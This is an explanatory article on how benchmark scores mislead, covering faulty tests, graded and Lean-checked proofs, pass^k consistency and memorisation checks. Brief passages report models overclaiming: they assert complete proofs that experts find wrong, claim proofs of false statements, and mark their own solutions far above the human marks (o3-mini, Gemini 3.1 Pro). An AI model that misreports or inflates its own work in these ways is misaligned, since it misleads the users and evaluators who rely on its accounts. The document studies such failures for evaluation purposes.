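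The studies also differ in that OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether they had rejected a particular patch that deserved merging. A task can have an unfair test even if every patch that failed it was wrong for another reason, which is more likely when the patches come from weaker models.

METR's standard was also higher, because maintainers can refuse working code over its style. They would have merged only about 38% of the patches that passed the tests. If they were equally strict with working patches that failed the tests, one acceptable patch would imply two or three working ones, or roughly 10% of the 27 issues. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's samples contain errors. Comparing these figures requires adjusting for differences in their tasks and standards.

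### Whether partial credit is a remedy

Partial credit reduces a faulty test's effect on the average score, but it does not show which programs are correct. If a correct program fails only the one faulty test in a suite of 20, and a wrong program fails only one valid test, both score 95%. Designers are also less likely to notice the faulty test and remove it, because it barely changes the average.

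Most SWE-bench tasks have only one test of the repair. If that test is faulty, a correct patch scores no higher than no patch at all, even with partial credit. In the pylint task with the unstated function name, the import error stops every test in the file, so a correct patch loses credit for all of them.

The results of individual tests are more useful for finding faults. If many otherwise successful programs fail the same test, the test may be wrong, although the programs may also share a mistake. Designers can then read the test or run independently written correct solutions against it. Running the reference solution is not enough, because many faulty tests were written to match it. Ten independent solutions will almost certainly expose a test that rejects half of all correct solutions, but they have a 40% chance of exposing one that rejects only 5%.

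## Final answers, graded proofs and machine-checked proofs in mathematics

Many mathematics benchmarks use *final-answer grading*, which marks a solution only by the number or expression it gives as its answer. It gives full credit or none, like strict accuracy on a coding problem with a single test. The grader does not check the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by a bad argument gets full credit.

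Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of $a + 1/a$ over all positive numbers $a$. A model tries 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 2.5 and 3.33, and answers 2. That is correct, but the argument covers only three numbers out of infinitely many. A real proof takes one line:

$$a + \frac{1}{a} - 2 = \frac{(a-1)^2}{a} \ge 0$$

The left side is zero when $a = 1$, so 2 is the minimum. For $a + 2/a$, the model's method would have produced 3, 3 and 3.67, and the model would have answered 3. The true minimum is $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.83, at $a = \sqrt{2}$.

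Final-answer grading can also reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as $\sqrt{2}/2$ instead of $1/\sqrt{2}$. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on newly held competitions, grades answers both with software that compares expressions algebraically and with a language model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of answers, all of which the team reviews by hand. This makes such grading mistakes easy to find, but checking the final answer can't reveal bad reasoning behind a correct one.

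### Lucky guesses

A random guess is more likely to be correct when a problem allows fewer answers. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess succeeds one time in a thousand. Math Kangaroo, a contest for younger students, offers five options per problem, so a random guess succeeds one time in five.

Suppose a model can solve a share $k$ of the problems and guesses the rest, each time with a chance $g$ of being right. Its score is $k + (1-k)g$. The share of its right answers that are guesses is $(1-k)g$ divided by that score, as in the earlier formula for false acceptances. A model that can solve half of the problems gets these results:

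| Possible answers | Score | Right answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 60% | 17% |
| 6 | 58% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses some problems with six answer options. Random guessing scores 16.7% on these problems, while always choosing the most common answer scores 26.0%.

Guessing can also be less accurate than chance if the guesser leans toward the wrong answer. Problem 3 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to determine which of two players, Alice or Bob, has a winning strategy in a game. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *Proof or Bluff?* that most of the models they tested argued for Bob, although the correct answer is Alice.

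### Marking the reasoning as well

A wide range of possible answers protects against random guesses but not against the kind of reasoning in the $a + 1/a$ example. Measuring how common such reasoning is requires grading the steps too.

Sheng and colleagues did this with IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new inequality problems written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 104 of the problems, the model chooses the relation between two expressions from six options. In the other 96, it finds the best possible constant, as in the example. One language model checks the final answer, and four more each check the steps for one kind of fault: a general claim based on a few cases, a logical gap, harmful rounding, or an arithmetic error. A solution counts only if it passes all five checks.

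| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of all models | 43.0% | 5.0% |

Grok 3 mini found almost twice as many right answers as o3 but wrote less than a third as many sound solutions. A limit on output length may partly explain o3's low answer score, since its share of fully sound solutions rose to about 31% when Sheng and colleagues raised the limit.

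Lucky guesses among the six options don't explain the drop, because the average fell further on the problems that ask for a constant and offer no options. It fell from 47.4% to 4.5% on those problems and from 39.0% to 5.5% on the relation problems.

The drop overstates how often a right answer came from wrong reasoning, because a logical gap can be a true step that the model left out. Logical gaps were by far the most common fault, appearing in 85% of solutions on average. The automatic checkers also make mistakes. The arithmetic checker agreed with human labels on only 71% of solutions, but it rejected few solutions in the main experiment, so it can't account for much of the drop. The logical-gap checker agreed with human labels on 96%.

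Human judges found a smaller drop in accuracy. For the *Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 proofs by language models, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it. On 112 final-answer problems from MathArena, the judges read only solutions that ended in the right answer. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. The judges had instructions on which omissions to tolerate, and the problems covered more than inequalities, where trying a few values often reveals the answer. How much final-answer grading overstates a model's ability therefore depends on the model, the type of problem and how much detail a marker demands, so no standard discount can correct for it.

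### Olympiad problems without a final answer

Four of the six USAMO problems in 2025 asked only for a proof, so they had no final answer to check. Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on all six problems, most of them within hours of the contest. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution out of 7, so one attempt at all six problems could earn at most 42 points.

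The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best with an average of 12.6 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. Yet the models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 admitted that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Training on final answers may have caused some of the errors. Developers often reward a model for putting the right answer in a box at the end, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem didn't ask for one. Problem 5 asks for all the numbers with a certain property, and QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it but then boxed only the number 2.

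These scores are now history. GPT-5.5 averaged 98.2% on the USAMO of 2026, and *Beyond Benchmarks* gives these results for it and four other models:

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |

The first column includes problems that the MathArena team selected because the leading models of 2025 failed them, so it is not simply the easier one. On the AIME alone, GPT-5.5 reached 97%. The models also rank differently in the two columns, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly more final answers than GPT-5.4 but wrote much weaker proofs. This reversal is weak evidence at best, because the team warns that contests this small can't rank models reliably.

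### Points for progress

The USAMO and the IMO both set six problems worth 7 points each. Markers follow a scheme that lists the steps of a solution and the points for each.

Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO is about writing $n^k$ in base $2n$. For $k = 2$ and $n = 5$ this is 25 in ordinary base 10, with digits 2 and 5. For $n = 7$ it is 49 in base 14, with digits 3 and 7, and for $n = 9$ it is 81 in base 18, with digits 4 and 9. The digits seem to grow with $n$. Contestants had to prove that for any $k$ and any number $d$, every digit is greater than $d$ once the odd number $n$ is large enough. The USAMO does not publish its schemes, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own:

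| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Rearrange it into a form that is easy to bound | 3 |
| Prove the bound | 2 |
| Choose a large enough $n$, and show that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits | 1 |

The steps of a proof depend on each other in a way that test cases do not. A program that passes four out of seven tests gives the right output on four inputs. A solution with the first two steps earns four out of seven points for progress toward a proof, but it hasn't yet shown that any digit is greater than $d$.

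Marking schemes can also limit or withhold credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for problem 2 of the same contest. A solution that stops after the second of four steps gets at most 3 points, one with a flawed final lemma gets at most 5, and one with a small gap loses 1. Checking particular examples or naming a theorem earns no points. An average over test cases has no such rules, so simple tests can inflate it.

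When markers give this little partial credit, the average score can be close to the strict score. On problem 4, a geometry problem, the eleven models earned about 66 of a possible 308 points, or 21%. Nine of their 44 solutions, or 20%, were correct, so nearly all of the points must have come from correct solutions rather than partial credit.

### How many proofs a total contains

Higher totals are more ambiguous. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. A contestant could earn 35 points with five complete proofs and no progress on the sixth problem, or with marks of 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5 and no complete proof. Both systems solved five problems completely and scored nothing on the sixth, but the total alone doesn't show this.

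The lower limit on strict accuracy derived earlier for programs also applies here, with 7 points in place of $C$ tests. If a model loses $L$ points over $N$ solutions, at least $N - L$ of them are complete, because each incomplete one loses at least one point. At most $N - \lceil L/7 \rceil$ can be complete. MathArena ran each model four times on the 2026 USAMO, for a total of 24 solutions and 168 points per model.

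| Result | Points | Complete proofs the total allows |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI, IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | 0 to 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4, USAMO 2026 | 160 of 168 | 16 to 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5, USAMO 2026 | 165 of 168 | 21 to 23 of 24 |
| Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026 | 42 of 42 | 6 of 6 |

GPT-5.4 could therefore have scored 95.2% by proving anywhere from two thirds to more than nine tenths of its theorems. Averages for single problems are ambiguous in the same way. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six publicly available models on the 2025 IMO, and GPT-5 came first with 16 points. It did not average the full 7 points on any problem. Its average of 5.3 on problem 4 over four runs could mean three complete proofs and one failure, or four incomplete proofs.

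A perfect score of 42 points at the IMO means that all six problems were solved completely. In July 2026 dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), became the first to earn one. Xiaohongshu submitted the solutions to the olympiad's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score. Huawei announced full marks for its own system in the same week, which would tie the two systems on both points and complete proofs.

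### How far markers agree

Ma and colleagues had more than one expert mark 41% of the 435 solutions in ProofBench, their collection of graded proofs. The marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In the Open Proof Corpus the judges gave only a verdict of correct or incorrect, and where two of them judged the same proof they agreed in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

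$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives $p$ of about 5%. The true rate may be higher, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and both can miss the same error if it is hard to see.

The similar agreement figures don't show which method is more reliable. Chance agreement gives verdicts an advantage. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct, so two judges who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 51% of the time. Judges can also give a proof marks within one point of each other while disagreeing about whether it is complete.

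A strict verdict also needs a rule for small slips. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, turned the marks in ProofBench into verdicts by counting 6 or 7 points as correct. Under this rule, two markers who give 5 and 6 points reach opposite verdicts, even though two who give 1 and 4 agree. Verdicts are therefore easy when most proofs are far from correct, as at the 2025 USAMO. For a model like GPT-5.5, which lost three points over 24 solutions, a single point can change the number of proofs counted as complete, and experts often differ by that much.

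#### Language models as markers

Expert marking is slow, so researchers would like models to do it, but the first attempts went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a verified solution for each USAMO problem. One, o3-mini, gave its own solutions 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human markers. Another, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

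Ma and colleagues then looked for a more accurate way to mark proofs. Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, o3 gave proofs that experts had rated from 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave strong proofs, rated from 5 to 7, 0.8 points fewer than when it had both documents. Without the documents, its marks were compressed toward the middle of the scale, apparently because it could not tell how much progress a proof had made. Adding both cut the average error from 1.68 points to 0.96, and adding the scheme alone achieved most of that reduction.

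The final system, *ProofGrader*, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Its marks are off by 0.93 points on average, and it gives too much credit about as often as too little. It tends to overrate proofs that follow the layout of the scheme or surround a false central claim with impressive techniques. It underrates correct proofs with an early slip, sometimes deducting points for the same flaw twice.

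They also compared marks with "correct" or "incorrect" verdicts by having each kind of marker choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. By the experts' marks, ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points, and those of a marker limited to verdicts averaged 2.48. A perfect chooser would have averaged 4.62. This is good evidence that marks work better for choosing between proofs, but weak evidence that the verdicts were wrong, because Mahdavi and colleagues note that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth 6 points or more. On the other 15, a marker with flawless verdicts would have rejected all 16 proofs and had to pick one at random.

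A different problem with verdicts by models is that their strictness depends on the instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues used a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, to judge 204 proofs, few of which were correct. With general instructions, it accepted practically every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With instructions written for olympiad proofs, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it rejected about one in eight correct proofs.

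High agreement with human verdicts does not show that a grader has followed the mathematics. On part of the Open Proof Corpus, Mahdavi and colleagues tested a rule that calls a proof incorrect if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise calls it correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's stronger models often separate sections with hyphens.

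By 2026 automatic marking had improved a great deal. For that year's USAMO, the MathArena team used three models as a jury, held a second round if their marks differed too much, and took the lowest mark. The jury gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8%, and the human reviewers gave it 74.4%. A jury was still safer than a single judge, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave itself 85.7% when it marked alone. The jury's and reviewers' marks were close partly because the reviewers read the jury's explanations before deciding. On the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the jury had found every fault. The wording of the marking schemes was a major cause of the remaining disagreements.

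### Proofs that a computer checks

Any of these markers can overlook an error. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, can rule out such errors within limits. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, which makes the rule as strict as a full pass.

A test suite checks only sampled cases, so a program that passes 770 tests may still fail on the next input. Lean does not rely on samples, and would check the algebra in the one-line proof about $a + 1/a$ for every positive number at once.

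The checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, one way to state that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 is to write that for every number $N$ there is a larger number $p$ such that $p$ and $p + 2$ are both prime. The first line below means this in Lean, and the second differs from it by one symbol.

```lean
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
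∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, Nat.Prime p → Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

The arrow means "if … then", so the second line requires only a larger number $p$ such that *if* $p$ is prime, then $p + 2$ is prime. Any larger even number above 2 works, because it isn't prime and the condition never applies. A beginner could prove this in a few minutes, and Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't establish anything about pairs of primes.

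Benchmark designers therefore have to check the statements. For ArXivLean, MathArena's set of 41 problems from recent research papers, a language model translates each result into Lean and a human expert checks the translation. A tool called Comparator then checks that a model has not used a quirk of Lean's syntax to change the statement's meaning. GPT-5.5 solved 17.1% of the problems, but correctly answered 74.1% of the research questions in a companion benchmark that asks only for final answers.

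That gap reflects the difficulty of writing formal proofs as well as missing mathematical ability. A proof may need thousands of lines of Lean, often about objects that nobody has yet defined in the language, and a proof that would satisfy a human reader scores zero until all of it is formalized. Petrov and colleagues call formal checking "overly punitive" for reasoning that is mostly correct. Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems from a university contest as the best model that wrote formal proofs.

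A reader can trust a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it. This matters because models still claim to have proved false statements. In a MathArena test, the team altered true statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 scored highest for not claiming a proof, at 71.7%, and the next-best model scored 37.7%.

A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann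 Hypothesis* (2026). People can trust the result without reading all 17 million lines, but they do have to read the statement, which says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. They also have to check that the Lean definitions behind the statement match the usual ones.

### Clarity and insight

A valid proof can still be hard to learn from. A shorter version of the Riemann proof followed on 25 November, with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own computer checks confirmed it. A strict score would rate the two versions the same despite the difference in length.

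Markers at the 2026 USAMO noticed similar differences among proofs written in ordinary language. They found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with clear sections and lemmas. Qwen3.5-397B's proofs were often too short and left out important details, which can lose points. GLM 5 tended to write long paragraphs that were hard to follow, but a proof loses no points for that under a marking scheme if the argument holds.

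All nine correct solutions to the 2025 geometry problem earned full marks, though they turned the figure into equations and worked through the algebra without a geometric idea that would explain why the result is true. Petrov and colleagues object that such methods rarely carry over to harder problems and do little to help anyone understand the figure. The solutions were still correct because the problem asked only for a proof.

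## Whether a full pass holds up under repetition and change

A full pass is a result for one program, from one run, under one set of requirements. People who call a solution robust can mean three different things:

- The program works on every valid input. The leap-year program that left out the century rule passed its tests but fails for 1900.
- The model solves the problem on every attempt. A model might remember the century rule in one run and forget it in the next.
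- The solution survives later changes to its requirements. A user might later want the program to cover years before 1582, when the Julian calendar had no century rule.

Strict accuracy on one run measures only whether the program works on the valid inputs the tests cover. Researchers measure consistency by running the model again, and they test how well a solution lasts by changing its requirements.

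### Any attempt or every attempt

Pass@k requires only one full pass in k attempts, whereas *pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts are full passes. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, where an agent has to be right every time. Researchers estimate it from the same counts as pass@k, $n$ runs per problem of which $c$ succeed, by averaging this quantity over the problems:

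$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k is the chance that k runs drawn at random from n runs on a problem all succeeded. If six of eight runs succeed, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while pass@2, the chance that at least one of the two drawn runs succeeded, is 27/28, or 96%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can score very differently on the other measures. For example, a model that always solves the same half of the problems and a model with an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt both have an expected pass@1 of 50%.

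| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half of the problems | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves each problem half of the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The erratic model is more useful to someone who can easily check results, because they can keep trying until one is right. For someone who can't, the steady model is better, because they can learn which tasks to give it.

A benchmark can require a program to pass every test and still allow several attempts at each problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported APPS results for the best of five candidate programs per problem. This raised GPT-Neo's strict accuracy on introductory problems from 3.9% to 5.5%, or from 39 problems to 55.

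### How consistent models are

For a given pass@1, pass^k is highest when the model either always or never solves each problem, in which case it equals pass@1. It is lowest when the model has the same chance of solving every problem, in which case it equals pass@1 raised to the power k. The same arithmetic applies to tests in a suite. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight. The limits for eight attempts are 2% and 61%, so GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others. The paper labels the 25% figure "pass@8", which elsewhere means at least one success in eight attempts.

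Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a measure that covers the whole range between the two. Their G-Pass@k is the chance that at least a share $\tau$ of k attempts succeed:

$$\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If $\tau$, the required share of correct attempts, is close to 0, one success is enough and the formula gives pass@k. If $\tau$ is 1, every attempt must succeed and the formula gives pass^k. Each model attempted every problem in a set of competition mathematics 48 times. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 74.1% on single attempts. It had a 76.3% chance of getting at least half of 16 attempts right, but only a 48.3% chance of getting all 16 right. On harder problems from the 2024 AIME, it scored 60.3% on single attempts and had a 15.6% chance of getting all 16 right.

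More capable models still show this gap on longer tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. A run succeeds only if it passes every hidden check, including checks that the agent changed nothing it should have left alone. The last column below, pass^20 divided by pass@1, is the share of a model's successful runs that came from tasks it solved all 20 times.

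| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Successes from fully reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are real counterparts to the two hypothetical models. Their pass@1 scores differ by less than one standard error, but the number of tasks Astra solved on every attempt was well over twice Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once. Astra came fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20, so a leaderboard based on single attempts would hide its main strength, consistency.

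Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, which is also a language model and can word its replies differently in each run. Pass^20 is also a severe standard, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each task would score only 54%. The choice of k should therefore depend on how the model will be used, and scores with different values of k are not comparable.

A small gap between the two measures can also mean that a model fails consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, ran each task three times. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54.2% on pass@3 and 31.2% on pass^3. On another group of 18 tasks, both of its scores were zero.

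#### Three models with the same score

Senior SWE-Bench tests agents on demanding software work and reports two scores. A "basic" solve passes the behavioural tests, while a "tasteful" one must also meet standards of code quality, such as avoiding bloat and following the project's conventions, as judged by two language models. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) announced in July that the benchmark would run every model three times and report pass@3 and pass^3 as well as pass@1.

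Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with a tasteful pass@1 of 34.7%. Each solved 33 of the 95 tasks that counted, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three. In total, 55 tasks were solved by at least one of them, so 18 were solved by exactly two models and 24 by only one.

If the three models' successes had been independent of each other, about 4 tasks would have been solved by all three models and about 69 by at least one. The actual figures lie between independence and complete agreement. They don't show how far the models differ in skill, because three runs of a single model would also disagree on some tasks. Fable 5 scored best on both pass@3 and pass^3, which is a better reason to prefer it than the tied score.

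The quality requirement made a bigger difference than the choice among these three. Opus 5 passed the tests on 59 tasks, a basic pass@1 of 62.1%, but about 26 of those patches fell short on quality.

### Mathematics problems with new numbers

Researchers alter a problem to check whether a model has memorised the answer, because a model can give the same memorised answer each time the original is repeated. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) describes how to turn each question into a small program that produces new numbers and the matching answer. A model gets credit for a problem only if it solves the original and every renumbered version. *UGMathBench* (2025) applies nearly the same rule to university mathematics and calls the result "effective accuracy". Both rules are forms of strict accuracy that use variants of a problem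 in place of test cases.

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, did this for well-known competition problems. One problem asks for the area of the region where $||x|-1|+||y|-1| \le 1$, which is 8. If 2 replaces each 1, the region grows and the area is 32, so a model that had memorised the original answer would get the variant wrong. Most problems have five variants. The "loose" score is the average over the variants, and the "strict" score requires all of them. These are the results for the AIME of 2025:

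| Model | Original problems | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.6% | 75.7% | 61.6% |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 81.7% | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score as the main one, but its drop from single-attempt accuracy combines the effect of changing the numbers with the effect of requiring five correct answers. A model can score lower under that requirement even if the numbers stay the same. Given o4-mini-high's single-attempt accuracy of 93.4% on the original problems, it could have scored anywhere from 71% to 93% if it had to answer each of them correctly five times. Its strict score of 76.7% is within that range, so inconsistency alone could explain the whole drop.

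The loose score is better evidence of memorisation because it doesn't require repeated success, and Yao and colleagues use it this way. For o4-mini-high it is 6.4 points below the original score, or about two problems out of 30, which is too few to prove much. The evidence is stronger for the small model Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, whose score fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on an easier contest. A direct control would be to repeat the original problems as many times as there are variants. *DynaMath* (2024), a benchmark of questions with pictures, comes close to this by measuring both how consistently models answer a repeated question and how well they handle ten variants of it.

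### Memorised answers and harder variants

A model may also do worse on a variant because the variant is harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints as well as its appearance. For example, a quadratic equation may no longer have whole-number solutions once its coefficients change. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) attributes a sharp drop in scores on altered problems from the Putnam, a university contest, to memorisation. That conclusion is safe only if the altered problems are no harder than the originals.

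Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, separated the two explanations by writing two new versions of each of 279 problems. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one, although the wording is almost the same. o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. Its similar scores on the original and simple versions give no sign that it had memorised answers. The 16-point drop on the hard versions could reflect their difficulty, so Huang and colleagues read some of the wrong solutions to see how they had gone wrong.

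One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. The hard version chooses three presenters in order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit between the other two, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right half of the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

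Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's wrong solutions by hand and estimated that misapplied memorised methods caused 40% of its errors. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The type of error still helps distinguish memorisation from difficulty, because if a changed problem were merely harder, the wrong answers should vary, with no particular tendency to match the original problem's answer.

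*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a simpler version of this check, which changes one number in a word problem and, as a control, rewords the problem without changing its meaning. A model that relies on memory may keep giving the old answer after the number changes, while one that works the problem out should change its answer.

### Familiar code under new names

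Models may also memorize code. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) measured how sensitive code models were to small changes in their input. Most models had sensitivity scores below 0.4 on most benchmarks, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, well above its scores elsewhere. The paper takes this as a sign that StarCoder had seen APPS in training, although high sensitivity can also mean a model's understanding is brittle.

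In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on SWE-bench Verified. They first gave each model a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, but no code. On more than 65% of the tasks, every model produced specific details that were not in the prompt. Some of these details, such as the name of the file at fault, could be good guesses. But on more than 18% of the tasks, the models reproduced parts of the actual patch or tests, which are much harder to guess.

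Chen and colleagues then disguised the tasks in four ways. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote code near the fault without changing what it did. Software translated the agents' commands back into the original names, so the benchmark's own tests still applied. Each score is an average over three disguised versions, so a model did not have to solve all three.

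| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of memorization. Renaming caused most of the decline for the three models in the table, while rewording the issue had little or no effect. In one Django task, the agent produced the same patch either way but needed 217 actions instead of 37 because it could no longer go straight to the right files.

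Renaming could also make code harder to understand for a reader who had never seen it, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that people had posted after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. A loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could have hidden. The number of actions the agent took is more convincing evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new issues. This suggests that most of the extra difficulty came from losing familiar cues rather than from worse names.

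### Agents that extend their own code

Disguising a project tests whether a model can work without familiar cues, but not whether the model's own code is easy to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems that each grow over three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total.

One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. At each checkpoint the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier files, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have to undo much of that work later.

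The benchmark has three solve rates:

- The core rate counts checkpoints where the program passes the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows.
- The isolated rate requires every test written for the current checkpoint, including tests of error handling and less obvious cases.
- The strict rate also requires every test from all earlier checkpoints.

This is the 196-checkpoint benchmark on Snorkel AI's leaderboard whose top scores were too close to rank. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page gives all three rates, shown here as numbers of checkpoints:

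| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 32 | 62 | 136 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 29 | 55 | 131 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 28 | 58 | 145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 28 | 63 | 139 |

Astra's program did everything the specification spelled out at 136 checkpoints, but at 74 of these it failed a test of error handling or of a less obvious case. At the other 62 it passed every new test, which counts as an isolated pass. Nearly half of these (30) were not strict passes, because the program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint.

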